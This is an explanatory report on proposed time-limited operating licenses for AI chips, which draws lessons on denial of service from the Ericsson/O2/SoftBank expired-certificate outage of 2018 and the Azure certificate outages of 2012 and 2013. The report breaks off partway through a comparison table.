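# Expired-certificate and license-server outages as evidence about time-limited AI chip licenses

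## Time-limited chip licenses and what happens when they lapse

The chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems currently work for as long as they have power. Some AI governance researchers propose that each chip should run only while it has a valid digital license, and should stop or, in some versions, slow down when the license expires. A government could then keep some control over chips after they are sold. Stolen chips would stop working within weeks, and a regulator could halt a dangerous project by declining to renew its licenses.

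The worry is that companies that bought their chips lawfully would also depend on renewals, and their machines would stop working if the renewals stopped coming. Nobody is known to have run such a scheme for AI chips, so there are no failures to count. But other industries have used expiring digital permissions for decades, and some bad outages began when one lapsed. In December 2018, a single expired certificate in software from Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecoms equipment, stopped mobile data at O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan. Such outages are the closest available evidence of how often, and for how long, chip licenses would stop people from using chips they are entitled to use.

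### Certificates, operating licenses and two ways to fail

Certificates and chip licenses both rely on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a short code, the signature, from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key produced the signature from that file. If someone changes even one character of the file, the check fails.

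A certificate is a signed file in which one party vouches for a key or a piece of software, and it carries an expiry date. When a browser opens a bank's website, for example, the bank's server sends a certificate in which a company that browser makers trust vouches that the server's key belongs to that web address. Certificates expire because thieves steal keys, web addresses change hands, and the company that signed the certificate can't reliably recall every copy. An expiry date limits how long a stolen key or a mistaken statement can do harm, but it also means that a sound certificate stops being valid on a fixed day unless somebody replaces it. If a manufacturer builds the certificate into a product so that the customer can't see or change it (a hard-coded certificate), only the manufacturer can replace it.

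An operating license is a digitally signed message that lets one particular chip run for a set time or amount of work. It works much like a prepaid electricity meter. The customer buys a code and enters it, and the meter adds the units, counts them down, and cuts the power at zero. Each code works only once and on only one meter. The license issuer is the body that grants and renews chip licenses, together with its servers and signing keys. The limit in an operating license is the means of control, rather than a precaution as in a certificate, because an issuer could never take back an unlimited license from a chip it cannot reach.

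An export license, by contrast, is a government's permission to ship goods abroad. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill that would require one for the export, re-export or in-country transfer of certain chips (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Officials enforce these licenses on people and companies. The chip itself holds no record of the license, so it runs just as well if it is smuggled.

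Whether a lapse causes an outage or only a nuisance depends on how programmers designed the software that checks for expiry. A fail-closed system stops or refuses when a check does not succeed. For example, a shop's card terminal declines an expired bank card even if there is money in the account. A fail-open system keeps working, usually with a warning, as a car does when its service is overdue and a light comes on. Browsers fall between the two, since many respond to an expired certificate with a warning page that users can click past.

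### One license cycle, step by step

The most concrete public design for an operating license is in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024). Petrie takes the idea, called Offline Licensing, from two January 2024 reports, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. Petrie then works out the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software it loads when it starts. The licensing is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection. Its owner can get the licenses through a web portal or even by email and load them by hand.

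Each license is a small file with an allowance of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip, and a serial number of its own. Clock cycles are the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time closely. The regulator signs the file, and the chip then goes through this loop:

1. At start-up, or when the previous allowance has run out, the chip searches its memory for a valid license. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. The device ID must match the chip, the allowance must be a sensible number, and the license number must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
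2. If it finds none, it returns an error message that asks for more licenses and does no computing until one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it records the license number in protected memory, so that nobody can use the license again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. While the chip works, the meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, that comes to

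10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A chip running continuously would therefore need about 54 licenses a year. A data center with 10,000 such chips would need about 1,470 a day, and Petrie expects owners to automate most of the licensing work.

Two design details make renewals more frequent or more awkward than in this calculation. The meter loses its contents when the chip loses power, so every restart discards the rest of the current license and starts another. And the safest place to record used licenses is memory whose bits can change only once. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept 100 week-long licenses, enough for less than two years. Petrie suggests making each license larger. That would also mean fewer renewals that could fail, but a regulator would wait longer for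 a chip to stop.

### Why silence has to mean stop

A regulator can't rely on a remote "off" signal to disable a smuggled chip. The smuggler can unplug the network cable or filter the traffic, and the regulator may not know which country the chip is in. Letting chips run unless they receive such a signal would be easier on honest owners, but a smuggled chip that never received it would keep running indefinitely. A fail-open license, which shows a warning when it lapses but lets the chip keep running, would do no better, because the smuggler would be the one to see the warning.

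Offline Licensing requires a chip to receive a new license periodically, and a smuggler cannot make one without the regulator's private key. As Petrie explains, the regulator revokes a chip's permission by not issuing new licenses. This only works if the chip fails closed, meaning that it stops working when its license expires.

Time-limited licenses hurt honest owners whose renewals go wrong. The licensing check cannot distinguish a smuggler whom a regulator has refused from a university whose administrator forgot to load a file, because in both cases the chip's meter is at zero and its memory holds no valid license. Any leniency therefore applies to both. A one-week grace period (time after expiry during which the product still works) would give the university time to load the file, but it would also give the smuggler an extra week of use.

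An honest owner can renew early. The renewal margin is the time left on a license when its holder normally renews it, and an interruption shorter than the margin does no damage. Petrie suggests that chips store several licenses for this reason. Two unused licenses of the sample size would keep a chip running for nearly two weeks without an issuer, provided it did not restart. But Petrie also wants to stop owners from hoarding licenses to use after a regulator halts approvals, and proposes that regulators could require proof that old licenses are used up before granting more. Since licenses saved for an outage could also be used after a halt, a rule strict enough to prevent hoarding would also shrink the reserves of honest owners.

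### Four ways an entitled user can lose service

Denial of service means that people entitled to use a machine cannot use it, whether because of an accident or an attack. With a license like Petrie's, this can happen in four ways, which differ in how many machines stop and who can repair the damage.

The simplest way for a license to lapse is a missed renewal, where the issuer is able and willing to renew but the new license doesn't get into the chip in time. An employee may have left, or the list of device numbers may have omitted a new rack of machines. Automation keeps people from forgetting, but a renewal script can break without anyone noticing until the spare time before expiry has run out. In Petrie's design, an afternoon with three power cuts would use up three stored licenses on every chip in the building. Loading licenses in the wrong order would also waste some, because a chip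 that has used number 12 will reject number 11 even if number 11 is unused. A missed renewal usually stops one owner's machines, and that owner can fix it quickly as long as the issuer responds.

A license may also lapse because the issuer is unavailable. The owner requests a renewal in time, but the servers are down or nobody can get at the signing key. Petrie proposes that a regulator approve and sign licenses while chip manufacturers distribute them from their existing servers, so renewal would depend on both organizations. To protect against a stolen key, Petrie also suggests that several regulators sign each license. If all of them must sign, the absence of any one blocks every renewal, whereas requiring only two of three signatures would allow for one absence. For chips that lack protected memory, Petrie offers a variant in which the chip creates a new request each time it starts and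 waits for a signed reply. Such a chip can't store licenses in advance, so any restart while the issuer was down would leave it idle. An issuer failure is also a common-cause failure, a single fault that stops many machines at once, and owners can do little except wait.

The issuer can also give a wrong answer while its systems appear to be running normally. It might refuse an entitled owner because of a clerical error, or sign a license with the wrong device number. Petrie would let a regulator cut off chips found missing at a random inspection, and an inspector who miscounts would then cut off chips that are still in their racks. Changing the signing key carries a similar risk. The chips check signatures against a public key in their firmware, so licenses signed with a new key would fail on every chip that had not yet received the matching update.

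Finally, the check itself can be faulty. A firmware bug or a failing memory cell can stop a chip even though its owner holds a correct license. Petrie's defense against tampering adds to this risk. A chip could take several readings of its own usage and compare them, but this would deter tampering only if a mismatch triggered something destructive, such as discarding the rest of the current allowance. An honest owner could then lose up to a week of running time to a stray reading. A bug that produced false mismatches would do this on every chip with the same firmware, and only corrected firmware would fix it, because the chips would discard new licenses too.

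An attacker could cause any of these on purpose, most obviously by knocking the issuer's servers offline. Petrie notes that regulators could delay licenses broadly if someone detected very dangerous capabilities in an AI system. Owners would then lose service because the scheme was working as intended.

### Where chip licenses stand in late 2026

No AI chip on sale in late 2026 is known to need an operating license. The evidence is strongest for Nvidia. Its Fleet Intelligence software reports where GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) are and how they are running, but Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that it cannot disable them or change their behavior. Nvidia has also stated that its GPUs have no remote shutdown mechanism, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*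 (2026). That statement does not strictly rule out a license that expires, but buyers would almost certainly notice if a GPU needed a new license file every week. For other makers, the only evidence is that no such requirement is known to have been announced, which is weaker.

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI computing to install it, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If the software stops reporting, Nvidia may ask why, but the GPU keeps working.

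Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version of licensing could be in use within a year, but that has not happened. He based this estimate on Nvidia's public description of its H100 chip, which implied that the chip already had the necessary security features. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, still listed offline licensing among the building blocks of a future "pause button" for AI training, and conceded that some of their mechanisms were not ready to deploy.

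American legislation has come close to time-limited chip licenses once. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips after sale and prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The second provision would have come close to an operating license, but the Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, kept only the tracking. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the act, when it was introduced that May, as requiring technology to verify a chip's location before export.

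Later drafts require less than that. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), filed in June 2026 as a proposed addition to the annual defense bill, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-center AI chips. A seller or the government could use it to verify whether anyone had diverted the chips to a forbidden destination. Location checks over the network, periodic on-site audits, or attestations from a trusted company would all qualify. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the department may require a report after a reasonable time for repairs. The scheme fails open, in the terms used above, because nothing in the text requires the chip to stop working. It also excludes chips inside the United States.

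It is less clear whether the bill forbids anything stronger. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's text is weaker. It provides only that nothing in the section should be construed to "direct" the Commerce Department to require features that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording does not ban such features. Another clause has the department study methods of preventing unauthorized use and allows it to require enhanced mechanisms afterward. That study might consider operating licenses.

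In early December 2026, the bill was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the final defense package, with minimal changes, alongside two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act restricts which chips companies may sell to China and who may use them remotely, and the Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment. As reported, neither of these two would make a chip's operation depend on a license.

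## Ericsson, 2018: one expired certificate stops mobile data at O2 and SoftBank

At 4:30 a.m. British time on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators. The British operator O2 lost mobile data for almost 23 hours, and SoftBank lost its 4G network across Japan for nearly four and a half hours. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), a press release published that afternoon, attributed the outages to an expired certificate in two versions of its SGSN-MME software. SoftBank's statement that day, reprinted by TelecomTV, reported the same failure at operators in 11 countries.

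Few outages of this kind are so well documented publicly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, used its legal powers to get information from O2, also questioned Ericsson, and published its findings in *O2 network outage* (2019). In Japan, two expert groups at the communications ministry questioned SoftBank in January 2019, and the ministry published the minutes. Ericsson promised a full analysis of the cause in its press release, but the most detailed public explanation known is in slides that SoftBank showed to the ministry.

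### What the failed switches do

A mobile network has base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and gateways, which connect the network to the internet. In a 4G network, the Mobility Management Entity (MME) decides which phones may connect and tracks where they are. The Serving GPRS Support Node (SGSN) does comparable work for data on the older 2G and 3G networks. Ericsson sells the two as a single product, which BTW Media describes as managing mobility and data sessions across all three generations.

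When someone turns on a 4G phone, the nearest base station forwards the phone's request to an MME. The MME checks the SIM card against the operator's subscriber records, arranges a route for the phone's data, and records which area the phone is in so the network can find it later. Web pages and videos travel through other machines, but a phone can't get a route to those machines without an MME. If every MME stops, a whole country loses service even though its base stations and internet gateways still work.

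SoftBank's customers lost 4G voice calls as well as data. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that they also lost a home telephone service and part of a home internet service, because both ran over the 4G network.

### How an expired certificate made the switches restart

In its slides, SoftBank traced the failure to a health monitor inside each 4G switch (SoftBank's word for the MME). The monitor checked the switch's workload and its management of user records, among other things, over an internal link encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web traffic. Such a link normally won't open if its certificate has expired. When the certificate in Ericsson's software expired, the monitor could no longer make these checks. The switch treated this as a system fault and restarted.

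Restarting a switch could not fix the fault, because the certificate was still out of date when the switch came back. SoftBank's diagram ends at the restart, but the switches presumably failed the same check after every restart, since service returned only after engineers had changed the software.

The switches were still capable of connecting phones. The previous version of the software had no such certificate, and SoftBank had run its network on that version for ten months. The certificate protected a link that subscribers neither used nor needed. SoftBank had not asked for it. According to the minutes of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' accident panel, *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回） 議事要旨* (2019), SoftBank explained that the certificate belonged to an extension that Ericsson had made at someone else's request.

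Both design decisions behind the failure are easy to defend. A secure link should refuse an expired certificate, and a switch that can't check its own health may well be in trouble. Together, the decisions let a fail-closed check on a minor internal link stop the entire switch. Nobody had intended the certificate's expiry date to control whether the switch ran, as the expiry date of an operating license would.

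### Why the spare switches failed too

SoftBank had plenty of spare equipment. Its *ソフトウェアに起因する通信事故の発生を踏まえた緊急点検について* (2019), which answers an emergency inspection by the ministry, describes the arrangement. All the switches ran at once as a pool, so if one failed, the others could take over. Each switch was a pair of machines, one active and one on standby. SoftBank divided the switches between centers in eastern and western Japan, with enough capacity to keep service going if one center was lost.

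Spreading switches across two centers protects well against fires, power cuts and broken circuit boards, which usually affect one place at a time. If each center had a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day, and the failures were independent, both would fail on the same day about once in a million days. But every switch had the same certificate, so the chance that they would all fail on December 6 was close to one. This was a common-cause failure, so adding more switches of the same kind would not have prevented it.

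SoftBank told the accident panel that the certificate expired at the same moment worldwide, 1:30 p.m. in Japan. That was 4:30 a.m. in Britain, when O2's data service failed, according to Ofcom. SoftBank's network failed nine minutes later, at 1:39 p.m. in Japan.

SoftBank deliberately ran the same software version on every switch, except during upgrades, because different versions might give customers slightly different services. The slides show the new version entering service on March 14, 2018, and the old one leaving on April 26, so the network ran on a mixture for about six weeks. If the certificate had expired in those weeks, some of the switches would have kept working. As a precaution, SoftBank started with as few switches as possible, watched them, and then extended the upgrade in stages. This is a good way to find faults that appear within days or weeks, but the certificate fault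 passed through every stage because it was set to appear nearly nine months later.

The fault did not affect 3G, but millions of phones tried to fall back on it at once and overloaded it, so people who had been using 3G all along also had trouble getting through. SoftBank restricted traffic to protect emergency calls. Hitoshi Aida, who chaired a ministry committee on network equipment, said at its January meeting that 3G had kept emergency calls possible, though they took some time (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *ＩＰネットワーク設備委員会（第45回） 議事概要*, 2019).

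### Four and a half hours in Japan, almost 23 in Britain

Alarms were coming from base stations and other equipment all over the country, and SoftBank's engineers could not tell from the alarms alone which machine had failed first. Two distant centers had gone down together, so they wrongly suspected the transmission links that served both. They started by undoing work that staff had been doing on the network that day. They finished isolating part of the transmission equipment at 3:04 p.m., but nothing improved.

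According to the slides, SoftBank identified the switches as the suspected cause at 3:54 p.m., two hours and 15 minutes into the outage. *平成30年度電気通信事故に関する検証報告*, the annual report of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' accident panel, gives slightly more detail. It states that engineers suspected the switches after an hour and 38 minutes and traced the fault to the software after two hours and 15 minutes. The report also describes a case, evidently this one, in which a core switch stored its logs only internally, so engineers couldn't read them promptly after it stopped.

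SoftBank restored service before the engineers confirmed that an expired certificate was the cause. Its representatives told the committee that Ericsson had first reported the same trouble at operators abroad at the same time, and then said that only operators with one particular version of the software had it. A different version would therefore probably work. SoftBank kept several older generations of its software on a backup server, and at 4:22 p.m. it began putting the previous one back on every switch.

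O2's incident team began work within 20 minutes of the failure, but Ofcom found that O2 and Ericsson needed around 12 hours to identify a fix that worked. The table shows both outages in British time, nine hours behind Japan.

| British time | SoftBank | O2 |
|---|---|---|
| 04:30 | Certificate expires | Certificate expires; 2G, 3G and 4G data fail |
| 04:39 | 4G fails across Japan | |
| 04:50 | | Major-incident team starts work |
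| 06:04 | Isolating transmission equipment brings no recovery | |
| 06:54 | Engineers trace the fault to the switches' software | |
| 07:22 | Return to the older version begins | |
| 08:35 | Western Japan recovers | |
| 09:04 | All of Japan recovers | |
| about 16:30 | | O2 and Ericsson have a working fix |
| 21:30 | | 2G and 3G data are back |
| 23:30 | | 4G starts to return |
| 03:12, December 7 | | 4G is fully back |

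O2's outage lasted about 18 hours longer than SoftBank's. About half of the extra time was spent finding a fix and half applying it. SoftBank began its repair two hours and 43 minutes after its network failed and finished an hour and 42 minutes later. O2 took about 12 hours to find its fix and then nearly 11 more to restore everything.

O2 restored service more slowly than SoftBank partly because it had lost data on all three generations of its network, while SoftBank still had 3G. Ofcom accepted that O2 had to bring service back in phases, because the fault had hit many systems and a rush of returning phones could have overloaded the network and caused further failures. Some calls and texts were still disrupted while data was coming back.

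The 12 hours are harder to explain. Ofcom attributed them to the unusual cause, but SoftBank's outage had the same cause, and SoftBank restored its network without knowing what it was. Ericsson was in contact with both companies. By 9:04 a.m. British time, SoftBank's whole network was running again on the older software, more than seven hours before O2 had a working fix.

O2 may have had no older version ready to install. Hiroshi Esaki, a member of the Japanese committee, praised SoftBank for keeping one and said he had heard that others had not, but he named nobody, so this is hearsay and may have nothing to do with O2. O2 may instead have come to depend on functions that the older version lacked. Both explanations are guesses, because Ofcom did not publish what O2's fix was or what the company tried beforehand. The records support only the narrower conclusion that SoftBank got running again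 in an afternoon because it had stored an older version and was willing to install it before anyone understood the fault.

O2's failure was at least three times as large as SoftBank's on a rough measure that multiplies lines by hours, a difference that the number of people affected doesn't show. SoftBank counted about 30.6 million affected lines, and LINE Mobile, a smaller company that used its network, counted another 100,000. The total for SoftBank was about 135 million line-hours. O2's 25 million direct customers account for 425 million line-hours in just the 17 hours before 3G returned. That figure leaves out customers of companies such as Giffgaff, Sky Mobile and Tesco Mobile, which ran on O2's network. The measure is rough because not everyone would have used their phone in those hours.

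### Why the tests missed it

Both operators tested software before putting it into service. SoftBank checked new and existing functions, ran the software under heavy load, and left it running to see whether it was stable. It did not set the clock forward to test later dates. The certificate was valid throughout the tests, so the software worked.

SoftBank could not have looked up the expiry date, because the certificate was hard-coded. Usually a certificate authority issues a certificate and the operator installs it as a separate file, so the operator can check when it expires. According to the accident panel's report, even Ericsson, the equipment maker, could not see this certificate, and only its subcontractor could. This is a Japanese account of Ericsson's internal arrangements, and Ericsson is not known to have confirmed it publicly. If this account is right, Ericsson would have had to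 get the expiry date from its subcontractor before it could tell SoftBank.

Ofcom found much the same at O2. The contract with Ericsson included conditions for testing, and Ofcom considered O2's testing procedures robust, but they were not designed to catch this kind of error in a supplier's development process. Before the outage, nobody had told O2 that the software contained a hard-coded certificate or that this might be a risk.

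Running the software with the clock set to its planned retirement date would very probably have caught the fault. An expired certificate stays expired, so the tester would not need to guess the exact day. But members of the Japanese panel and committee warned against relying on this kind of test, because software might misbehave only on one particular day, such as Christmas, and then work again. Aida pointed out that an attacker could plant a similar fault and that nobody would know which date to try.

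### What the outage cost

The outage disrupted more than web browsing. Computer Weekly's *O2 outage highlights importance of software certificate audits* lists Transport for London and several National Health Service trusts among those affected. In Japan, people couldn't make payments with QR codes, some delivery services stopped working properly, and customers crowded into phone shops. SoftBank's staff handled about 21,000 inquiries from individual customers over the following two weeks.

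O2 gave customers on monthly contracts a credit worth two days of their airtime subscription (MoneySavingExpert, 2018). Prepaid customers got 10% extra on a top-up, or 10% off extra data for mobile broadband. For most contract customers, the credit covered roughly twice the length of the outage. Anyone who lost money because of the outage had to claim for it separately.

It is unclear how much Ericsson paid. Press reports at the time put the bill at up to £100 million. ITPro's *O2 outage* called the figure speculation, and *Ericsson facing £100 million damages bill for network outage* called it a rumor and added that not all of the money would go to O2. Neither company is known to have announced a settlement, so the £100 million is not a confirmed cost of the outage.

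The outage came as SoftBank's parent company was about to sell shares in the mobile business to the public, in a sale that might raise $21 billion. Nussey (2018), in *SoftBank mobile services disrupted ahead of bumper IPO, shares drop*, reported that the parent's shares fell by as much as 6% that day. The one-day fall is weak evidence of what the outage cost, because share prices move for many reasons.

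### What the regulators found and what SoftBank changed

British law required O2 to take all appropriate steps to protect, so far as possible, the availability of its network. Under Ofcom's guidance, an operator keeps this duty even when it buys equipment or services from someone else. Ofcom still found no breach. It concluded that O2 had suitable contracts, tests and lines of responsibility, and that further precautions against this fault would not have been technically or commercially feasible beforehand.

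The last part of that finding is open to question. SoftBank made future-date tests a rule on December 10, four days after the outage, which suggests the test itself was neither difficult nor expensive. The finding is stronger if Ofcom means O2 had no reason to think of such a test, since nobody had told it about the certificate.

Ofcom said that from then on operators should seek specific assurances that suppliers have proper policies for certificates. For critical software, the assurances should also cover whether suppliers monitor developers' compliance with those policies, document exceptions, and test whether a certificate could take the network down. Ofcom also added questions about certificate expiry to its regular checks on operators.

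Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote more detailed guidance after inspecting the country's three large mobile operators. It found that all three tested new software in stages but urgently needed a way to manage expiry dates they couldn't see. In July 2019 it added recommendations to its network safety standards. Operators should tell suppliers in their contracts not to hard-code certificates in important switch software, make sure that someone keeps track of every expiry date, and store several older versions of the software. The ministry warned that an older version might not offer every current function, so operators should work out in advance how to keep a minimum service going. The ministry's *令和６年度電気通信役務の安全・信頼性の確保に係るモニタリング* lists certificates and software licenses in network equipment among the items to check at designated operators in fiscal 2024.

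By the end of December 2018, SoftBank had reviewed the expiry dates of certificates in all its commercial equipment and shortened its emergency procedure for going back to older software. By January 31, 2019, it had moved the switches to software that let its own staff see and renew the certificate. The expiry date was no longer hidden, but SoftBank now had to remember to renew the certificate.

One member of the accident panel thought a longer validity period would have been a simpler way to prevent the outage. No outside certificate authority had issued the certificate, so its life did not need to be short. The member suspected that the engineer who issued it had not thought about how long it should last. SoftBank's record supports the argument for a longer period, because the previous version of the software had left service after ten months. A certificate valid for even a few years would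 probably have outlived the software version that contained it. The panel also heard that no particular length is correct, and that the important thing is to track the expiry date and renew in time. A long validity period helps only if someone retires the software before the certificate expires.

SoftBank also bought switches from a second supplier and had them in place by June 26, 2019. Different software would be unlikely to contain the same certificate, so most customers could still have service while engineers repaired the main switches. Panel members agreed that this would have helped in December, but said it would be dangerous to treat a second supplier as a general cure. Two products may not work together as expected, and one failure might set off another. One member said management and running costs could double or triple. SoftBank replied that the two suppliers' switches would differ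 in what they could do, so it was thinking of keeping the new ones only as a reserve.

The remedy closest to the original mistake was a change in how the switches respond to faults. In its slides, SoftBank proposed that a switch restart only for faults that make stable service difficult, and otherwise keep running and raise a warning. An expired certificate on the monitoring link would then have alerted the engineers without causing an outage. In January 2019 SoftBank had only begun to discuss this change with the developer. The accident panel's report for the year gives completion dates for SoftBank's other main remedies, including the second supplier, but not for this one.

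## Microsoft Azure, 2012 and 2013: faults in creating and renewing certificates

O2 and SoftBank lost service because nobody who ran their networks knew that a certificate was about to expire. Software that tracks the dates and handles renewals is an obvious remedy, and the one Petrie expects for chip licenses. Microsoft already had such software in its cloud computing and storage service, then named Windows Azure, but certificate problems still caused outages on February 29, 2012, and February 22, 2013. Microsoft published a detailed post-mortem of each. No regulator is known to have checked these accounts, as Ofcom did with O2's, but Microsoft is quite frank in them about its own mistakes.

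### A certificate that would have expired on February 29, 2013

Azure's customers ran their applications on virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) describes two small programs that managed them, a guest agent inside each virtual machine and a host agent on the server. The host agent had to send the guest agent secrets, such as the certificates for a customer's website. Each new guest agent therefore created a "transfer certificate" and gave the host agent the public half, which the host agent used to encrypt the secrets so that only that guest agent could read them.

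A transfer certificate lasted one year. The guest agent calculated the end date by adding one to the year of the current date. On February 29, 2012, this gave February 29, 2013, which does not exist. The guest agent could not create a certificate with that end date, so it shut down.

The fault appeared at midnight UTC, which was 4 p.m. on February 28 in Pacific time, the time zone Microsoft used in both post-mortems. It affected only virtual machines created after then, because those already running had certificates from earlier days. It would have gone away after 24 hours, because certificates created on March 1, 2012 would have had a valid expiry date of March 1, 2013. Members of the Japanese panel later warned that a future-date test could miss this kind of one-day fault.

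### How automatic recovery spread the fault

Azure's software normally repaired failures without human help. On leap day, the repair went like this:

1. The host agent waited 25 minutes for the new guest agent to make contact. When it heard nothing, it reset the virtual machine and started it again.
2. After three such failures on a virtual machine that had not yet run any customer's code, the host agent reported the server as faulty. Its logic was that a software fault would have produced an error message, so silence had to mean broken hardware.
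3. The Fabric Controller, the software in charge of a cluster of about 1,000 servers, took the server out of use until a person could investigate. It then recreated the server's virtual machines on other servers.
4. Each recreated virtual machine needed a new transfer certificate, which its guest agent could not create. After three more timeouts, the host agents reported those servers as faulty too.

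The hardware was fine throughout. The third step did the most harm because it moved working virtual machines to other servers, where they could not start. For example, if only one of a server's six virtual machines was new, that one would cause the server to be taken out of use, and all six would then fail on as many as six other servers.

To limit this, Microsoft had designed the Fabric Controller to stop moving virtual machines and halt its own software updates in a cluster when too many servers there were waiting for investigation. Some clusters reached that threshold at 5:15 p.m., exactly three timeouts after the bug appeared, because Microsoft was in the middle of updating them. The alarms alerted staff, and developers found the bug at 6:38 p.m.

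At 6:55 p.m., Microsoft switched off service management in every cluster worldwide, which it had never done before. Customers could no longer start, change or enlarge their applications, but applications already running continued. Most of those with several virtual machines stayed available, though some had less capacity. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012) reported that, according to Microsoft, the problem affected fewer than 3.8% of hosted services. Microsoft gave this figure during the outage, so it may leave out some later damage.

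### The hurried repair

Microsoft had a corrected guest agent by 11:20 p.m. and finished testing it at 1:50 a.m. By 5:23 a.m., Microsoft had restored service management to most clusters after an outage of about ten and a half hours.

Seven clusters got a different repair because they had only just begun the software update when the bug struck, so their servers had a mixture of old and new versions. According to Microsoft, engineers decided to reinstall the older host agent on all of these servers, together with a corrected guest agent. They tried this on one server, and its virtual machines started and looked healthy. An update normally takes many hours because the Fabric Controller avoids interrupting all of an application's virtual machines at the same time. This time, the engineers updated every server in the seven clusters at once, at 2:47 a.m.

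The package's networking component was written for the newer host agent and did not work with the older one. Every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those that the leap-day bug had not affected. The test on one server had missed this because nobody had checked whether its virtual machines could reach the network. Access Control Service and Service Bus ran in those clusters, so applications elsewhere that relied on them were also affected.

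Engineers sent out a corrected package at 5:40 a.m., and the clusters were largely working again by 8:00 a.m., a little over five hours after the bad update. Staff spent the rest of the day restoring corrupted servers by hand. Microsoft declared all services healthy at 2:15 a.m. on March 1, more than 34 hours after the bug first appeared and ten hours after it would have stopped by itself. Waiting for the bug to stop would have left customers without service management for most of a day, but in those seven clusters it would probably have done less damage than the repair did.

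SoftBank's later rollback was safer because it reinstalled a complete older version, whereas the package for the seven Azure clusters combined incompatible old and new parts.

### Azure Storage loses encrypted access worldwide

Azure Storage held customers' data as blobs (files such as images and video), tables, and queues of messages. Customers could reach it over HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic, or over plain HTTP. Each type of storage had one HTTPS certificate, which Microsoft used in every region. According to Microsoft's post-mortem of the 2013 outage, the three certificates expired within three minutes of each other, starting just before 12:30 p.m. Pacific time on February 22. HTTPS connections to Azure Storage then failed worldwide. Spreading servers across regions did not prevent the outage, just as having two centers did not prevent SoftBank's.

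HTTP still worked, and some customers quickly switched to it, regaining access to their data but without encryption. Others could not get around the problem. According to Microsoft's *Bad day*, Team Foundation Service, a Microsoft product that stored programmers' source code, was mostly down for about nine hours because it fetched its files from Azure Storage over HTTPS. Its staff found no way to reduce the damage. Customers also had trouble creating virtual machines, but machines already running were unaffected, according to a status message in Dice's *Azure Crash Blamed on Expired SSL Certificate* (2013).

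### Why the renewed certificates were not in use

Azure tracked these certificates through an internal service, the Secret Store, which scanned the certificates it managed weekly and warned the responsible team from 180 days before expiry. For the storage certificates, the warnings began in late August 2012. The team was then supposed to obtain a new certificate, include it in the next version of its software, and record it in the Secret Store. Microsoft reported that its teams did this hundreds of times a month, so the routine usually worked.

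The storage team renewed its three certificates on January 7, 2013, 46 days before the old ones expired. It recorded them in the Secret Store and added them to a future release of the storage software, but did not flag the release as containing certificates. Higher-priority releases went out first, and the old certificates expired before the new ones were deployed. The expiry warnings had stopped in January because the Secret Store checked its own records, which listed the new certificates, while the servers were still using the old ones.

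Microsoft's monitoring detected the outage at 12:44 p.m., and the engineers traced it to the expired certificates within an hour. By 1:15 p.m. they were working on several possible repairs. They had the replacement certificates, but most customers did not get HTTPS back until 10:45 p.m., more than ten hours after the first expiry.

The engineers spent most of that time working out how to install the new certificates safely. A normal software release would have taken many hours to reach every server, so they decided to replace the certificates on the servers directly. The Fabric Controller interfered with this because it held a description of how each server should be set up, including its certificates, and tried to reset any server that didn't match it. The engineers finished developing and testing a method that worked at 6:22 p.m. They applied it first in the US West data center, from 7:20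 to 8:50 p.m., and then everywhere else.

Microsoft said that an earlier outage, presumably the leap-day one, had taught it to test a repair properly before using it. It found several problems with the new method during testing. The testing made the outage longer, but there was no second outage like the one in 2012.

Microsoft's post-mortem puts the end of the outage at 12:09 a.m., 11 hours and 40 minutes after it began. An earlier Microsoft statement, *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate*, gives 8:00 p.m. on February 23 for full availability, almost exactly when a complete update of the storage software finished. According to the post-mortem, this update did not reduce availability, so 12:09 a.m. is probably the right end time for nearly all customers.

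### Issue, deliver, install, verify

Renewing a certificate takes four steps, and a step can fail even if the one before it succeeded. In 2012, Azure failed to create new transfer certificates. These were not renewals, but a renewal also begins with creating a new certificate.

| Step | What has to happen | Leap day, 2012 | Azure Storage, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
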